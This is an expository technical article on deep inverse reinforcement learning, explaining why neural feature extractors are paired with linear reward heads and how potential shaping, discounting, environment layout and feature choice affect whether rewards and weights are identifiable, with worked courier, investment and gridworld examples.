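# Neural features with a linear reward head in deep inverse reinforcement learning: reasons for the split and its effect on identifiability

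## Inverse reinforcement learning, reward features and identifiability

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does, from behaviour. For example, an algorithm might observe how a person drives or picks a route across town, then search for a reward function that would make those choices sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Economists have studied almost the same problem as IRL since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

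Many IRL methods compute the reward as a weighted sum of features. A feature map φ turns a state or an action into a vector of numbers, and a weight vector w sets how much each number counts. In early work, researchers wrote the features by hand. In deep IRL, a neural network (the feature extractor), often a convolutional network that takes images as input, computes them, and w is the network's final layer (the linear head). Any network that ends in a linear layer fits this description, so it does little to distinguish one method from another. How the features are trained or fixed matters more, especially for identifiability. Identifiability means that unlimited data would single out one answer, or one answer up to a stated set of changes.

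### The inverse problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is its expected discounted reward, E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)]. The forward problem is to find a good policy when r is known, whereas IRL tries to infer r from observed behavior when the rest of the process is known.

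Suppose a courier at the gate of a park has to reach a depot. One action crosses the lawn and reaches the depot in a single step. The other follows a path to a corner, and a second step leads from there to the depot. The trip ends at the depot, and no further reward accrues. The discount factor γ is 0.9. An observer who sees the courier take the path more often than the lawn cannot tell from the trips whether the courier dislikes walking on grass or dreads the depot and is putting off the arrival.

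Ng and Russell described the same difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and called it degeneracy. Any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, which always includes a reward of zero everywhere. They addressed this with a heuristic that prefers rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

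A linear reward has the form

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a).

For the courier, φ might have two entries, one equal to 1 when a step crosses grass and one equal to 1 when a step ends at the depot. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the feature expectation of a policy as the expected discounted sum of features along its trajectories, μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)]. Because w is constant, it comes out of the expectation, and the value of the policy follows in one line:

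E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = w·μ(π).

Crossing the lawn has feature expectation (1, 1). Taking the path has (0, 0.9), because the agent arrives one step later. With weights (−1, 5), crossing the lawn has value 4 and taking the path has value 4.5.

Early work assumed this linear form for several reasons. Ng and Russell wanted to handle state spaces that were infinite or too large for a separate reward in every state, and a linear approximation let them still solve the problem by linear programming. Abbeel and Ng used the example of driving on a motorway, where people can easily list what matters (following distance, speed, the curb, pedestrians, lane changes) but find it very hard to specify the weights that trade these off. A linear reward puts the listed features in φ, so only the weights have to be learned. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier,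 Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) adds that a reward that depends on features generalises, because it forces similar states to have similar rewards and carries over to other scenes described by the same features.

A linear reward also guarantees that two policies with nearly the same feature expectations have nearly the same value under every weight vector of bounded size, including the unknown true one. Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on this fact. It finds weights under which the expert beats all policies found so far by the largest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds that policy to the pool, and stops once the margin falls below a tolerance. The number of demonstrations that suffices grows roughly as k log k for k features and does not depend on the number of states. In their gridworld, 128 cells on a side, 64 features replaced 16,384 separate state rewards.

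Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward. Imitation in an unchanged environment doesn't require this, because matching the expert's feature expectations is enough. The linear form does require well-chosen features. If no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward exactly, the performance guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest residual.

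### Soft-optimal policies and the maximum entropy model

A strictly optimal courier with weights (−1, 5) would take the path every single time, and one trip across the lawn would refute the model. Real demonstrators are less consistent. The common repair is to assume a soft-optimal policy, one that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus:

E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)))].

Here H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and λ is a temperature that sets the size of the bonus. The solution has a closed form. Write Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) for the value of taking action a and continuing soft-optimally, and V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) for the value of the state. Then

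π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Better actions are more probable but not certain. At λ = 1 the courier's two options differ in value by 0.5, so the courier takes the path about 62% of the time. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person always picks the option with the highest value, but that each option's value includes a random shock the observer cannot see.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought this kind of model into IRL by way of feature matching. Many distributions over paths reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, on the ground that it adds no preference beyond what the matching requires. In a deterministic environment that distribution is

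P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z(w),

where f(path) is the sum of the features along the path and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. Fitting w means maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated paths. The likelihood has a single peak, and its gradient is simply the demonstrator's average feature counts minus the counts the model expects. When the two agree, the fit is done. For environments with random transitions they used an approximation that treats the randomness as having little effect on behaviour.

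The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and covered over 100,000 miles of driving on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. The model described each route with 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a baseline that predicted the fastest route. The gain is modest, but the reward had only about two dozen weights.

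Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that the path model implicitly treats the demonstrator as myopic, because each step enters the formula only through its immediate reward. This objection has force when there is discounting or transitions are random, but it seems much weaker for a deterministic route problem without discounting. There, multiplying the soft-optimal action probabilities along a path cancels the value terms except at the two ends, which leaves exactly the formula of Ziebart and colleagues at λ = 1.

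### What one demonstrator leaves open

Suppose now that the data are unlimited, so that the observer knows the soft-optimal policy π exactly, along with the transition probabilities, γ and λ. Cao and colleagues determined which rewards fit. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

is a reward for which π is soft-optimal, and v is the value function that goes with it. No other rewards fit.

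To prove this, let Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the probabilities π(a|s) sum to one in each state, the formula for V above gives v(s). The reward just defined therefore satisfies the equation linking Q, r and V, which has only one solution for a given reward. So v is the value function and π is the soft-optimal policy for that reward. Conversely, if π is soft-optimal for some reward, rearranging the formula for a soft-optimal policy puts that reward into this form, with v equal to its value function.

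Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk unknown entries. A policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so n numbers remain free, one per state. The courier's problem has three states and four state-action pairs (two at the gate, one at the corner, and one for staying at the depot). The courier's behaviour gives one number, the odds of taking the path rather than the lawn, so three remain free.

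Restricting the reward to the two features helps, though not enough. The observed odds impose a single equation on the two weights, and a whole line of weight vectors satisfies it:

| Weights (grass, arrival) | Value of lawn | Value of path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 5) | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, −5) | −5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |

The top row shows the courier who dislikes grass and wants to arrive, and the bottom row shows the courier who dreads the depot. Both take the path 62% of the time.

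This freedom is known as potential shaping, which means adding v(s) minus the discounted expected v(s′) to a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, as a way to give a learning agent extra guidance without changing which policies are optimal. The optimal policies stay the same because the additions cancel along a trajectory, as the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering. If two rewards both fit the theorem of Cao and colleagues, subtracting one from the other cancels the policy term and leaves only a potential-shaping term. In the courier's case, v is 9 at the gate, 10 at the corner and 0 at the depot, and adding the corresponding shaping term to the bottom row's reward produces the top row's. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states that two rewards share a soft-optimal policy if and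 only if they differ by potential shaping, and credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving this for the economists' model in 2002. Kang explains that behaviour reveals which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's attraction is immediate reward and how much is what comes afterwards.

Rewards that produce identical behaviour in the original environment are equally good there, but people usually want a reward so that they can use it elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, stress that rewards which fit the same demonstrations may induce different policies in a new setting. Suppose a bench is added at the gate, so that the courier can also wait there and receive zero reward. A reward-maximising courier with weights (−1, 5) still sets off along the path, but one with weights (0, −5) stays on the bench forever.

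More varied data can resolve this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward can determine it up to an added constant if they have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. Suppose a second courier is more impatient, with γ = 0.5. This courier takes the path 18% of the time under (−1, 5) and about 92% under (0, −5), so its choices distinguish the two explanations. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant cannot be determined in general, because adding the same amount to the reward at every step never changes a policy. They also give rank conditions for identifying rewards over known features.

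### When the scale survives

Potential shaping does not include multiplying the reward by a positive number. This is correct for soft-optimal demonstrators at a known temperature, because scaling the reward changes their behavior. Doubling the courier's weights from (−1, 5) to (−2, 10) increases the difference in reward between path and lawn from 0.5 to 1, which raises the share of path trips from 62% to 73%. An observer can therefore infer the reward's scale from how often the demonstrator errs. If the temperature λ is unknown, the observer can identify only the ratio of reward to temperature, not the scale itself.

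The scale of the weights can never be recovered from a strictly optimal demonstrator. Doubling the weights gives the same policy, which takes the path every time, and so does any other pair of weights that puts the path ahead by any amount. Rawat and Rust describe strict optimality as the limit of the soft model as the temperature falls to zero, where the best action has probability one and every other action has probability zero. The observer therefore learns which action is best in each state, but not by how much or how the other actions rank. A reward of one for whatever the demonstrator did in each state, and zero for everything else, is enough to make the behaviour optimal.

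*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much optimal actions and soft-optimal policies reveal about the reward. Knowing all the optimal actions in a fixed environment determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, which are changes that leave the same actions best in each state, even if the margin changes. Scaling and potential shaping are special cases. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown that these are the only changes that preserve the optimal actions in every environment, but demonstrations in one known environment leave many more changes possible. A soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and, when the reward may depend on the next state, up to moving reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward the same.

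These results assume that the demonstrator follows the assumed model exactly. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal, or random in exactly the way the softmax formula requires. The scale is probably the least robust quantity the soft model recovers, because it is inferred entirely from the demonstrator's rate of mistakes.

### From the reward to its weights and features

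So far, the question has been whether the data determine the reward function. When the reward is built as w·φ, a separate question is whether the reward function determines w and φ.

If the features are known and linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero everywhere unless all the weights are zero, then each reward has exactly one weight vector w. Any uncertainty about w is therefore uncertainty about the reward. In the courier example, the two features are known and independent, so the weights are uncertain only because a whole line of rewards fits the odds at the gate.

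Identifying the reward does not identify the learned features or their weights. Suppose the behaviour of the two couriers with different discount factors determines the reward completely, and a network has learned it without error. The network could still have multiplied its grass feature by ten and divided the matching weight by ten, or mixed the two features and compensated in the last layer (a change of feature basis), and no behaviour in any environment would reveal the difference. This doesn't affect route planning, which uses only the reward, but it matters to anyone who wants to read the weight on grass as a measure of how much the courier minds walking on it.

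## Linear rewards over known features: an investment model

If the features are given, an observer only has to find the weights, and demonstrations often determine those completely. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* lists restricting the form of the reward and adopting a normalisation as two ways to narrow down a reward that behaviour determines only up to potential shaping. A normalisation like the one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) picks one of the fitting rewards by convention, so it adds no knowledge about the demonstrator. Restricting the reward to a short list of features, however, amounts to claiming that nothing else matters to the demonstrator. An investment model from Rolland and colleagues is a good test of how much such a claim can narrow down the reward.

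### Two firms with the same reward

A firm decides in each period how much to invest. Its state is its capital stock k and productivity z, and its action is a rate of investment a. Capital depreciates at rate δ, so next period's stock is k′ = (1 − δ)k + ak. Productivity follows its own random process, ln z′ = ρ ln z + ε, where ε is a normally distributed shock with standard deviation σ. Rolland and colleagues put capital and productivity on a grid with 20 levels each, which makes 400 states, and allow 20 rates of investment. Without further assumptions, the reward has 8,000 unknown entries.

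The observer sees two soft-optimal firms that share a reward but face different volatility, with σ = 0.02 for one and σ = 0.04 for the other. The theorem of Cao and colleagues expresses every reward that fits a firm's behaviour in terms of that firm's unknown value function. Because the firms share a reward, the two expressions must agree for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′).

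The observer knows the policies, the transition probabilities and the discount factors. This leaves a linear system with one equation per state-action pair and 2n unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂ in each of the n states. Once the system determines v₁, the observer can compute the reward.

The observer can never determine an added constant, since adding 1 to every reward only raises v₁ by 1/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by 1/(1 − γ₂) in all states. The rank of the system's matrix, which counts the independent constraints on the unknowns, is therefore at most 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if and only if the rank reaches this maximum. Cao and colleagues had already stated an equivalent condition, but a computer can check this version directly. The rank reached its maximum of 35 in each of 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states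 and 5 actions.

The rank for the two firms is 552, far below the maximum of 799 for 400 states. With 800 unknowns, that leaves a 248-dimensional family of rewards, all of which fit both firms perfectly.

The calculation also assumes that the observer knows how heavily each firm discounts the future. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward fits or exactly one does (up to a constant), and it may not be the true one. In their experiments with more than two demonstrators, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so adding demonstrators can reveal a wrong assumption.

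### Variables the agent cannot influence

Part of the shortfall arises because productivity is exogenous, meaning that its next value depends only on its current value, and not on the action or the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains an exogenous variable, no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant.

To see why, suppose that the firm's manager enjoys boom years and receives a bonus g(z) that depends only on productivity. The expected discounted sum of the bonus is the same whatever the firm does, so the bonus never alters a decision. The same is true in any other environment where the firm cannot affect productivity. Each of the 20 productivity levels can have its own bonus, which accounts for 20 of the 248 dimensions. Capital contributes more dimensions because the two firms differ only in the volatility of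 productivity. A shaping term built from capital alone is therefore the same for both firms, and comparing them cannot rule it out.

This ambiguity does not always matter for prediction. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with two demonstrators predicts optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing a demonstrator there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. The condition holds for a third firm with σ = 0.6, 15 times the volatility of the second, so the observer could predict how that firm invests without knowing the reward. In a gridworld where a random wind pushes the agent, four demonstrators under different wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under any other wind distribution.

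### Adding three named features

Suppose now that the reward is a weighted sum of three quantities:

- sales, z(k′)^θ, with the exponent θ set to 0.55 so that extra capital brings diminishing returns;
- the capital left after depreciation, (1 − δ)k;
- investment, ak.

The true weights are (1, 1, −1). Each unit of sales is worth 1, the firm can sell its remaining capital at a price of 1, and each unit of investment costs 1. An analyst could read sales off the firm's income statement and capital off its balance sheet, so these features have a meaning outside the model.

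The weights are now unknowns too. Each state-action pair has a second equation, which sets w·φ(s,a) equal to the first firm's expression for the reward. With d linearly independent features, the system has 2n + d unknowns. If some weighted sum of the features is constant everywhere, the added constant remains undetermined and the rank is at most 2n + d − 1. Otherwise the rank can reach 2n + d, in which case the data also determine the constant.

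In the investment model the rank is 803, or 2·400 + 3. Rolland and colleagues conclude that the reward is exactly identifiable and confirm this numerically. The bonus for boom years is no longer a possible explanation, because no weighted sum of sales, capital and investment depends on productivity alone.

### The condition for a single demonstrator

Known features can also make the weights unique when there is only one demonstrator. Two weight vectors w and w′ fit the same soft-optimal policy exactly when their rewards differ by potential shaping, that is, when some function v satisfies

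(w − w′)·φ(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

for every state and action. The weights are therefore unique if and only if no nonzero combination of the features equals a shaping term.

People don't choose features at random, so their features can violate this condition even when a count of dimensions suggests it should hold. With n states and k actions, shaping terms take up n of the nk dimensions of possible rewards, and the features take up d. Two random subspaces of these sizes would meet only at zero as long as d is at most n(k − 1), which is 7,600 in the investment model. But a constant feature, for example, is always a shaping term when the problem never ends (take v = 1/(1 − γ) everywhere), so no demonstrator can reveal its weight.

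A problem with two states shows both possibilities. In each state the agent can stay or switch, and γ is 0.9. Taking v = (0, 1) gives the shaping feature in the first row below. The second row is an indicator of state 2.

| Feature | (1, stay) | (1, switch) | (2, stay) | (2, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping term | 0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Indicator of state 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that starts in state 1 collects a discounted total of 0 from the shaping feature, whatever it does. For example, if it switches at once and then stays in state 2 forever, it loses 0.9 on the first step and then earns 0.1 per step, and these later earnings add up to 0.9 after discounting. An agent that starts in state 2 always collects a total of 1, so the weight on this feature could be 5 or −500 without changing the agent's behaviour.

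The indicator isn't a shaping term. If it were, its zeros in the first two columns would force v to be zero in both states, which contradicts the ones in the other two columns. Its weight w therefore has a unique value. Being in state 2 is worth w more than being in state 1, so the log-odds of switching out of state 1 are 0.9w/λ. With w = 1 and λ = 1, the agent switches 71% of the time. An observer who sees that frequency and knows λ can solve for w.

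Whether a weight is identifiable also depends on the other features in the list. If one feature is the indicator and another is the indicator plus the shaping term, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same behaviour. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, not how it divides between them, even though either feature alone would have a unique weight.

Applying the same test to the investment model gives an awkward result. Take v to be the capital stock itself. The shaping term is then

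k − γ((1 − δ)k + ak),

which is a weighted sum of the second and third features. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, it equals 0.21 times remaining capital minus 0.9 times investment. In the model's original equations, before anyone puts them on a grid, a firm with weights (1, 1, −1) therefore behaves exactly like one with weights (1, 1.21, −1.9), for which investing costs almost twice as much. A second firm that differs only in the volatility of its productivity doesn't help, because its capital follows the same equation and the same term cancels for it too.

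The full rank of 803 must then come from the grid. Next period's capital will often fall between two levels or above the highest one, so the discretised transitions no longer satisfy the equation for capital exactly. Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small perturbations. For transition matrices estimated from data, they instead check whether the relevant singular value is large enough compared with the estimation error. Their recovery of the weights is correct for the discretised model, but it is weak evidence that we could infer what capital is worth to a real firm from its investment behaviour. Two firms with different discount factors would be a better source, because no change in these weights is a shaping term under both.

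### Deadlines and the layout of the environment

So far the problem has had an infinite horizon. A single demonstrator can reveal much more if the task lasts a fixed number of steps T, the observer sees how the policy changes as the deadline approaches, and the same reward applies at every step. Over a trajectory, shaping adds v(s₀) − γᵀv(s_T) to the return. The last term depends on the final state, so if the agent can influence that state, shaping changes its behaviour and the observer can detect it.

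The environment's layout determines whether the agent has this influence. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) represents an environment as a graph whose nodes are state-action pairs, with an edge wherever one pair can follow another. It considers deterministic environments that have one starting state and in which every node can reach every other. For a long enough horizon, the soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle.

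If a piece on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square at every step, the starting square and the number of moves determine the colour of the final square. Raising the reward on all black squares and lowering it on all white ones then adds the same total to every trajectory of a given length from a given start, so behaviour doesn't change and can't reveal the difference in reward. Letting the piece stay put on even one square breaks this pattern. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze should design the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is.

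Random transitions can remove the information again. In their counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random state. One state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but the agent still chooses its actions uniformly at random, as it would if all rewards were equal.

In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) give conditions that also cover random transitions. They use linear algebra to compute the subspace of reward changes that leave the policy unchanged over the whole horizon. The reward is identifiable up to a constant when this subspace contains only constant changes, which a computer can check in polynomial time. The test succeeds in a 25-cell grid with a horizon of 15 steps. It fails if moves can no longer leave the agent in place, which is consistent with the chessboard argument. It also fails when a wall forces an agent that starts in the bottom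 left corner to travel up the left-hand column, because the rewards in that column can then change without affecting the policy.

When the reward is linear in known features, it can be changed without affecting behaviour only by a change that leaves the policy the same and lies in the span of the features. This is the single-demonstrator condition applied to a task with a deadline. Shehab and colleagues placed two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, in the grid with the wall, and used the negative distance to each as a feature. In three of the four placements they show, the reward was recoverable exactly, and in the fourth up to a constant. The constant is undetermined when some weighted sum of the features is the same everywhere. This happens when the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances always sum to eight. Raising both weights by the same amount then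 changes every reward equally, so behaviour determines only the difference between the weights.

The deadline no longer helps identify the reward if the reward can change over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a different reward at each step and extends the theory to very general state and action spaces. In this setting, behaviour again determines the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to state-action pairs that the demonstrator never reaches.

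### Choosing the simplest reward

Rewards that vary over time therefore need some other restriction. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the simplest reward that fits, using either of two measures of simplicity. They don't assume known features.

One is the number of times the reward changes. The algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, which provably gives the fewest possible switches. It needs a lot of data. In a 25-cell grid with a horizon of 50 steps and five true switches, it recovered all five from the exact policy or from 8 million trajectories, but found only 1.1 on average from 200,000 trajectories. It never found more switches than there really were.

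The other measure is the number of features. If the rewards for successive time steps form the columns of a matrix, and every reward is a weighted sum of the same few features, the rank of the matrix is at most the number of features. Minimising rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. In a test with two true features, one marking a home cell and the other a water cell, the recovered reward carried over well to a grid with new barriers. Its policy achieved a log-likelihood of −1.252 on trajectories generated with the true reward, compared with −1.250 for the true reward's policy and −1.324 for maximum entropy IRL, which was given the true features but assumed a reward that never changes.

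The method recovers the features only up to a change of basis, so Shehab, Tercan and Ozay had to align the recovered features with the home and water features before comparing them. This alignment requires already knowing the home and water features.

### When the true reward lies outside the span

All the results for known features assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine how ambiguity changes when only a restricted set of rewards is considered. Restriction can never increase the ambiguity and often reduces it. For example, if the set contains only rewards that pay out on a single transition, no two of them differ by potential shaping. But restriction helps only if the true reward belongs to the set and the learning algorithm always returns a member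 of it. If the set has only one member, there is no ambiguity, but the demonstrations have no influence on the answer.

The two-state problem shows how this can mislead. Suppose the agent gains 1 for each step it begins in state 2 and loses 0.5 whenever it switches, but the observer's only feature is the indicator of state 2. At λ = 1, the agent leaves state 1 about 65% of the time and stays in state 2 about 84% of the time. The observer's model requires these two frequencies to be equal. Data from state 1 alone would give a weight of 0.70, and data from state 2 alone would give 1.81. Maximum likelihood on one long trajectory gives 1.53, which is nearer the state 2 value because the agent spends most of its time there. The true weight is 1, and more data would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true weight.

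In this case the observer can detect the problem, because no weight reproduces both frequencies. Adding a feature for switching fixes it and lets the observer recover the weights (1, −0.5) exactly. The policy in this problem provides only two independent numbers, so with a third feature the weights would no longer be unique. A longer list of features is more likely to include what the demonstrator cares about, but also more likely to include a combination that behaviour cannot reveal.

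A reward built on the wrong features can still fit the demonstrations perfectly. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step that ends in state 2, rather than for every step that begins there. No weight on the indicator gives this reward, but a weight of 1.11 reproduces the behaviour exactly because the two rewards differ by a shaping term. That weight is also unique, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the demonstrations. The mistake appears only when the observer uses the fitted reward in a different setting. For an agent with the same true reward but a discount factor of 0.5, the fitted reward gives a 64% chance of switching out of state 1, while the actual chance is 73%.

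## Maximum entropy deep inverse reinforcement learning: features learned from demonstrations

In the two-state problem, adding a feature for switching fixed the model, but someone had to guess that this feature was missing. Guessing is harder when the state is a map or a camera image. Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum of hand-made features with a neural network and trained the whole network on demonstrations, so their method, DeepIRL, learns the features φ and the weights w together.

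### The limits of hand-made features

Hand-made features could be very specific. Roboticists modelling table tennis included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. For maps and images, engineers usually segmented the scene and computed distances before learning. If this preprocessing discards something that matters to the demonstrator, the reward cannot depend on it.

A linear reward also cannot represent an interaction between features unless someone supplies that interaction as a feature. Objectworld, a common benchmark, is a grid of scattered coloured objects. A cell has a positive reward if it lies within 3 cells of colour 1 and within 2 cells of colour 2, a negative reward if only colour 1 is close enough, and zero reward otherwise. Suppose these rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and the features are two indicators, one for each colour being close enough. A weighted sum that correctly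 gives −1 for colour 1 alone and 0 for colour 2 alone must give −1 to a cell near both, where the true reward is 1.

Earlier researchers had automated part of the search for better features. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) built features as logical conjunctions of simpler ones, such as "near colour 1 and near colour 2", and kept those that were relevant to the demonstrated behaviour. Choi and Kim (2013) learned conjunctions jointly with their weights. With the right conjunction, Objectworld's reward becomes linear, but some rewards need hundreds of conjunctions. The model in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popovic and Koltun, 2011) instead stores reward values at a set of reference points and predicts the reward of any other state from the points with similar features. Wulfmeier and colleagues objected that a reward that varies sharply needs many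 reference points, and that every prediction becomes slower as points are added. The computation needed to evaluate a trained network does not depend on the number of demonstrations.

### How the network learns from visits

The DeepIRL network takes a map with one input vector per cell and outputs one reward per cell. It is fully convolutional, so it applies the same filters everywhere and keeps the layout of the map. With filters one cell wide, a cell's reward depends only on that cell's input, while wider filters also use the inputs of neighbouring cells. If the last layer is linear, the layer before it outputs the features φ(s).

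Training maximises the log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. The transition probabilities must be known. Each round has five steps:

1. **Forward pass.** The network computes r(s) for every state.
2. **Soft value iteration.** The algorithm applies the equations for Q and V in turn, with λ = 1 and no discounting, until the values settle. It holds the value of the goal at zero. The result is the soft-optimal policy for the current rewards.
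3. **Expected visits.** Starting with probability 1 on the start state, the algorithm pushes this probability forward through the policy and the transitions, one step at a time, and removes whatever reaches the goal. Summing over the steps gives E[μ(s)], the expected number of visits to each state.
4. **Comparison.** The algorithm subtracts these expected visits from the demonstrator's average visits, μ_D(s).
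5. **Backpropagation.** The differences pass back through the network as an error signal, and every layer's weights change accordingly.

Writing θ for all the weights in the network, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

Σₛ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ.

The first factor is the effect of a state's reward on the log-likelihood, and the second is the effect of the weights on that reward. If the demonstrator visits a cell three times per trip on average and the model predicts an average of one visit, the error signal there is +2, so the update tends to raise the reward of that cell and of others with similar inputs.

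The 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues is the special case of a network with a single linear layer and no bias. If r(s) = w·f(s) for fixed features f, then ∂r(s)/∂w = f(s), and the gradient becomes

Σₛ μ_D(s) f(s) − Σₛ E[μ(s)] f(s).

This gradient is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's expected counts, as before. In a deeper network, the gradient for the linear head has the same form, with the learned φ in place of f. Without weight decay, training cannot converge until the model matches the demonstrator's average counts of the learned features. But the features keep changing during training, and the likelihood no longer has a single peak as a function of the weights.

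*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the difference in visits is exactly the gradient of the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions only when transitions are deterministic or the data are unlimited. When transitions are random and the data are finite, it is the gradient of a related objective, which differs from the likelihood by a term that measures how lucky the demonstrator was with the transitions.

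### Two synthetic benchmarks

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. They sampled demonstrations from an optimal policy but made 30% of the actions random. They measured how much value, according to the true reward, is lost by acting optimally for the learned reward, both on the training map and on new random maps. They reported most results as curves.

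The Objectworld grid had 32 × 32 cells, and the agent could move in four directions or stay put. The inputs were either distances to the nearest object of each colour or binary indicators for whether that distance was below each possible threshold. Linear maximum entropy IRL could not capture the reward well with either kind of input. The Gaussian process model produced a good reward from few demonstrations, and DeepIRL matched it as the number of demonstrations increased. DeepIRL overfitted slightly more when the map contained extra colours that did not affect the reward.

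The second benchmark, Binaryworld, favours a network more clearly. Each cell is randomly blue or red, and its input lists the colours in the 3 × 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are blue, and zero otherwise. Recolouring one cell can therefore turn a positive reward into a negative one.

DeepIRL recovered this reward accurately in an example with 128 demonstrations and clearly outperformed the other methods. The Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards, so its reward was too smooth and often wrong for colour patterns absent from the demonstrations. The conjunction method of Choi and Kim also did poorly. Wulfmeier and colleagues say it would need 2⁹ = 512 conjunctions, one for each pattern. Covering only the patterns with a nonzero reward would still take 252 conjunctions (126 for patterns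 with four blue cells and 126 for those with five).

A network needs far fewer features. Let n be the number of blue cells, which a hidden unit can compute by adding up its inputs, and let uₖ = max(0, n − k). If the two nonzero rewards are 1 and −1, then four hidden units and a linear head reproduce the reward exactly:

r = u₃ − 3u₄ + 3u₅ − u₆.

| Blue cells n | u₃ | u₄ | u₅ | u₆ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
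| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The feature extractor does the work that a person would otherwise do by adding "exactly four blue cells" to the list.

### From precomputed features to raw maps

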